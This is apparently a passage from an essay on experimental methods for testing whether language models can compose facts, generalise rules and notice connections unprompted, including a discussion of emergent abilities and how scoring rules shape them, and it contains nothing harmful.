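The gap is about 2.6 standard errors. A guesser would get 18 or more right only about 1.2 per cent of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the model did something besides guessing. The evidence is weaker if the researcher ran ten such tests on different sets of facts and reported only the best result, because a guesser would score 18 or higher in at least one of the ten more than 11 per cent of the time.

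The size of the effect is a separate matter. As a share of the distance from guessing to perfect combination, it is

(0.09 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. With 2,000 questions and 180 right answers, the score would be more than 8 standard errors above chance and still cover only 5 per cent of the distance. More questions make us surer that an effect exists without making it any larger. A real example is the result of Shaki and colleagues, whose models beat chance on relations such as a < c but not consistently.

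The model may have got 18 answers right by combining the facts for eight or nine questions and guessing on the others, or by leaning slightly towards the right answer on every question. Asking again in new wordings would help to distinguish these explanations, because in the first case the model should get mostly the same questions right again.

A test of this size can also miss a real effect. The usual standard accepts a result only if a guesser would reach it less than 5 per cent of the time, so the model needs at least 16 right answers. A model with a true success rate of 9 per cent would get fewer than 16 right in a little over a quarter of such tests.

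### A result for and against each ability

The table applies when the experimenter has used the relevant controls and confirmed that the model has learned the underlying facts. The experimenter should run each test twice, once with the model answering immediately and once with it writing out its reasoning first.

| Ability | Would count as the ability emerging | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
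| Use a fact in a new form | The model reverses facts it has seen in only one direction, and correcting the original also corrects the reversal | It reverses only the facts it practised reversing, however many others it practises |
| Combine two facts | It joins two invented facts that never took part in any combination during training | It stays at chance although it recalls both facts and can join them in writing |
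| State the rule behind examples | It states an arbitrary new rule that also fits its own predictions for inputs outside the training range | It predicts well, but the rule it states does not fit its predictions |
| Know things about its data | When two sources contradict each other equally often, it believes the one with the better record and can say why | It believes whichever claim was more frequent or more recent |
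| Report what training taught it | Its reports fit its own behaviour better than its answers about AI in general do, and change when the behaviour changes | They have no such advantage, even for behaviour that differs a lot between models |
| Notice a connection unprompted | During another task it brings up true links more often than a copy trained without them | It brings them up no more often than that copy, although it can state them when asked |

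Some of these requirements are stricter than those in published experiments. For example, most reversal tests check only whether the model gives the right name. They don't correct the fact in one direction and check whether it has also changed in the other.

Some of the results in the right-hand column have already been found in small models. They are evidence that those models lack the ability, but they would be evidence against networks in general only if they persisted in larger models with more varied training.

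### Why a trend says more than one score

A score of 9 per cent might be the most that a kind of network will ever reach, or it might be the first sign of an ability that larger networks will have in full. If four models of increasing size score 5, 6, 9 and 20 per cent on the same questions, the second is much more likely, because one good score might be luck but four scores would seldom rise in order by chance.

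Scores that rise with model size could still reflect memorisation, since larger models also memorise more from each leaked passage. The experimenter should therefore run the controls at every size too. Better memory could explain a rise in scores on real two-hop questions if scores on invented ones stay at chance, but not if both rise together.

Scores can also change direction during training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out that controlled studies of two-hop questions usually train a network to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. They built Baton, a family of looped transformers that passes the bridge entity to the second round in the form used for input words. When trained only on answers, two of its three versions answered almost every question whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop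 training example.

When Zhang and Chen trained Baton on every token, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell. The network could still recall both facts but failed at the second hop. A researcher who tested it only at the end would have underestimated its earlier ability, and one who stopped at the peak would have missed the decline. With grokking, the risk is stopping too early, because a network that still fails long after memorising its examples may succeed later.

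### Gradual growth that looks sudden

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, the failure of every current model is weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

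Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Over 92 per cent of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two scoring rules. Exact match gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability

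p^L

The table applies this to an answer of five tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

When answers are scored by exact match, the model seems to have almost no ability at first and then to acquire it quickly, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. This affects questions like the one about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize, because a name like "Camilo José Cela" takes several tokens.

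The other rule gives credit only if the right option is the model's most probable answer. Suppose there are 20 possible cities, and on every question the right one has a probability of 4.9 per cent while the others share the rest equally. The score is zero. If training raises that probability to 5.1 per cent, the right city becomes the most probable on every question, and the score rises to 100 per cent. Real questions differ in difficulty, which would make the rise more gradual, but a tiny change in probability still produces a large change in the score.

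Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one instead of requiring an exact match, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also asked more questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under the exact-match rule, which earlier tests had been too short to detect.

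Success rates may multiply in a similar way along a chain of facts. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions. If each further hop also succeeded 60 per cent of the time, it should answer about 36 per cent of three-hop questions and 22 per cent of four-hop questions. It answered 34 per cent with three hops, but was at or near chance with four. Compounding is therefore enough to explain the drop from two hops to three, but the drop at four suggests another obstacle. Perhaps the network runs out of layers, or the four-hop questions may have used harder facts.

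### Jumps that survive a better score

As Quanta Magazine noted, other scientists think this work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two large multiple-choice tests at many points in training, using accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

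Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both sides. They trained hundreds of small transformers on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually. A researcher who trained one network at each size could therefore see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

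They found a similar split in a language model. They reset part of the final layers of the 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and retrained 80 copies on text that was one-tenth multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. Others scored 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, or higher. Much of the jump therefore came from learning the format, which is a reason to measure knowledge and format separately.

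In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. They compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all those with 160 million weights or more did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs. The jump in performance came at the same time as a change in which earlier tokens the network attended to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the network from just before it, the earlier network recovered most of the improvement.

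One network can acquire an ability abruptly even if the average over many networks rises smoothly. If an ability appears in 30 per cent of runs at a given network size, a single run will miss it 70 per cent of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. Small networks are cheap enough to train repeatedly. Allen-Zhu estimates that training one model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000, and he varied the learning rate between runs instead of repeating them with different random seeds.

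*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before claiming emergence, including a continuous score, varied prompts and a search for internal measures that change before the visible jump. In a two-hop test, that measure could be how well the upper layers can use a bridge entity that the lower layers have found. If it improves while the answers are still no better than chance, the network is probably acquiring the ability.

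### Testing for a connection without asking about it

A direct question is a poor test of whether a model can notice a connection on its own. Picking fish oil and Raynaud's out of 25 million pairs of substances and diseases takes about 25 bits, or 25 yes-or-no answers. Someone who asks about that pair has already supplied those 25 bits, and the model's yes-or-no answer adds only one more.

The experimenter can give the model less help by naming one item and asking what might affect it, asking for any interesting connection, or giving it an unrelated task. Testing the same links at each level of help would show how much a model needs.

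*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) describes a test in which a network must find a connection without being told which one. The network learns from examples which "children" belong to which "parent" in an invented web of items. It then has to produce new sets of two children followed by the parent they share. Because the children come first, the network has to choose a parent before it outputs anything. The researchers expect this order to be harder to learn than one that starts with the parent. The test uses facts stored in the network's weights, but it fixes in advance exactly what kind of connection the network must produce.

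*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) gives the DiscoPER system a collection of data and scores its findings against a hidden list of nine patterns. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system found eight of the patterns, and the data supported 72.7 per cent of its claims. With Claude Opus 4.6, it found only four, but the data supported 76.5 per cent of its claims. Both measures are necessary because a system that claimed every possible connection would find the whole list. However, the system could consult the data during the test, so the results are weak evidence of what a network connects in its weights.

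If a test uses real discoveries, the model may again be remembering the answers. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their field, so that a model can't simply recognise the terms. A strong model might still recognise the problem. The puzzle also gives the model the problem to solve, as a prompt for a vintage model does.

A test of unprompted noticing could use invented facts and an ordinary task:

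1. One set of training documents says that the plant at Velm cools its pumps with dorrin oil. Another set says that dorrin oil cracks rubber seals within a year. No document mentions both Velm and the seals. The experimenter creates 500 such pairs of facts.
2. A second copy of the model trains on the same material, except that dorrin oil is harmless and some other oil cracks the seals.
3. The experimenter asks both copies for a maintenance plan for the pumps at Velm, without mentioning oil or seals.
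4. A judge who doesn't know which copy wrote a plan checks whether it provides for the early failure of the seals.
5. Afterwards, in a separate conversation, the experimenter asks the first copy directly how long the seals at Velm will last.

The experiment needs the second copy because any sensible plan might include checking the seals. Suppose the first copy allows for the hidden problem in 60 of 500 cases and the second in 20. The link then made a difference in about 40 cases, or 8 per cent. If the first copy also answers 400 of the direct questions correctly, it can make most of the connections but seldom makes them unprompted. If it answers only 40, its main difficulty is making the connections even when asked.

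The task should give the model a reason to use the link. A model asked to summarise a document may leave the link out because a good summary stays with the document. A maintenance plan is a better task because a good plan has to account for the cracking seals. When the model can reason in writing, the judge should count links found in that reasoning separately, because the model may have recalled the facts about the plant one at a time and connected them only after writing them down.

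An experimenter could also give a model no task. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) lets base models write freely, then has language models from a different family rate the text for surprise and connection, and uses the median of several ratings. Where the training corpus is public, it also checks whether the wording already appears there. Changing the subject periodically raised the ratings, while feeding a model its opening premise or its own earlier text did no better than leaving it alone, so part of the apparent spontaneity came from outside the model. Because a surprising connection can be false, a test of whether models notice connections needs ones whose truth the experimenter has fixed in advance.

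A model may detect a link but not mention it if its training as an assistant discouraged digressions. To check for this, one could fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of useful remarks about other facts and repeat the test. If it then mentions the planted links but few false ones, it could probably detect them before the fine-tuning and lacked only the habit of mentioning them. If it mentions true and false links equally often, it has learned to make such remarks without detecting the links.
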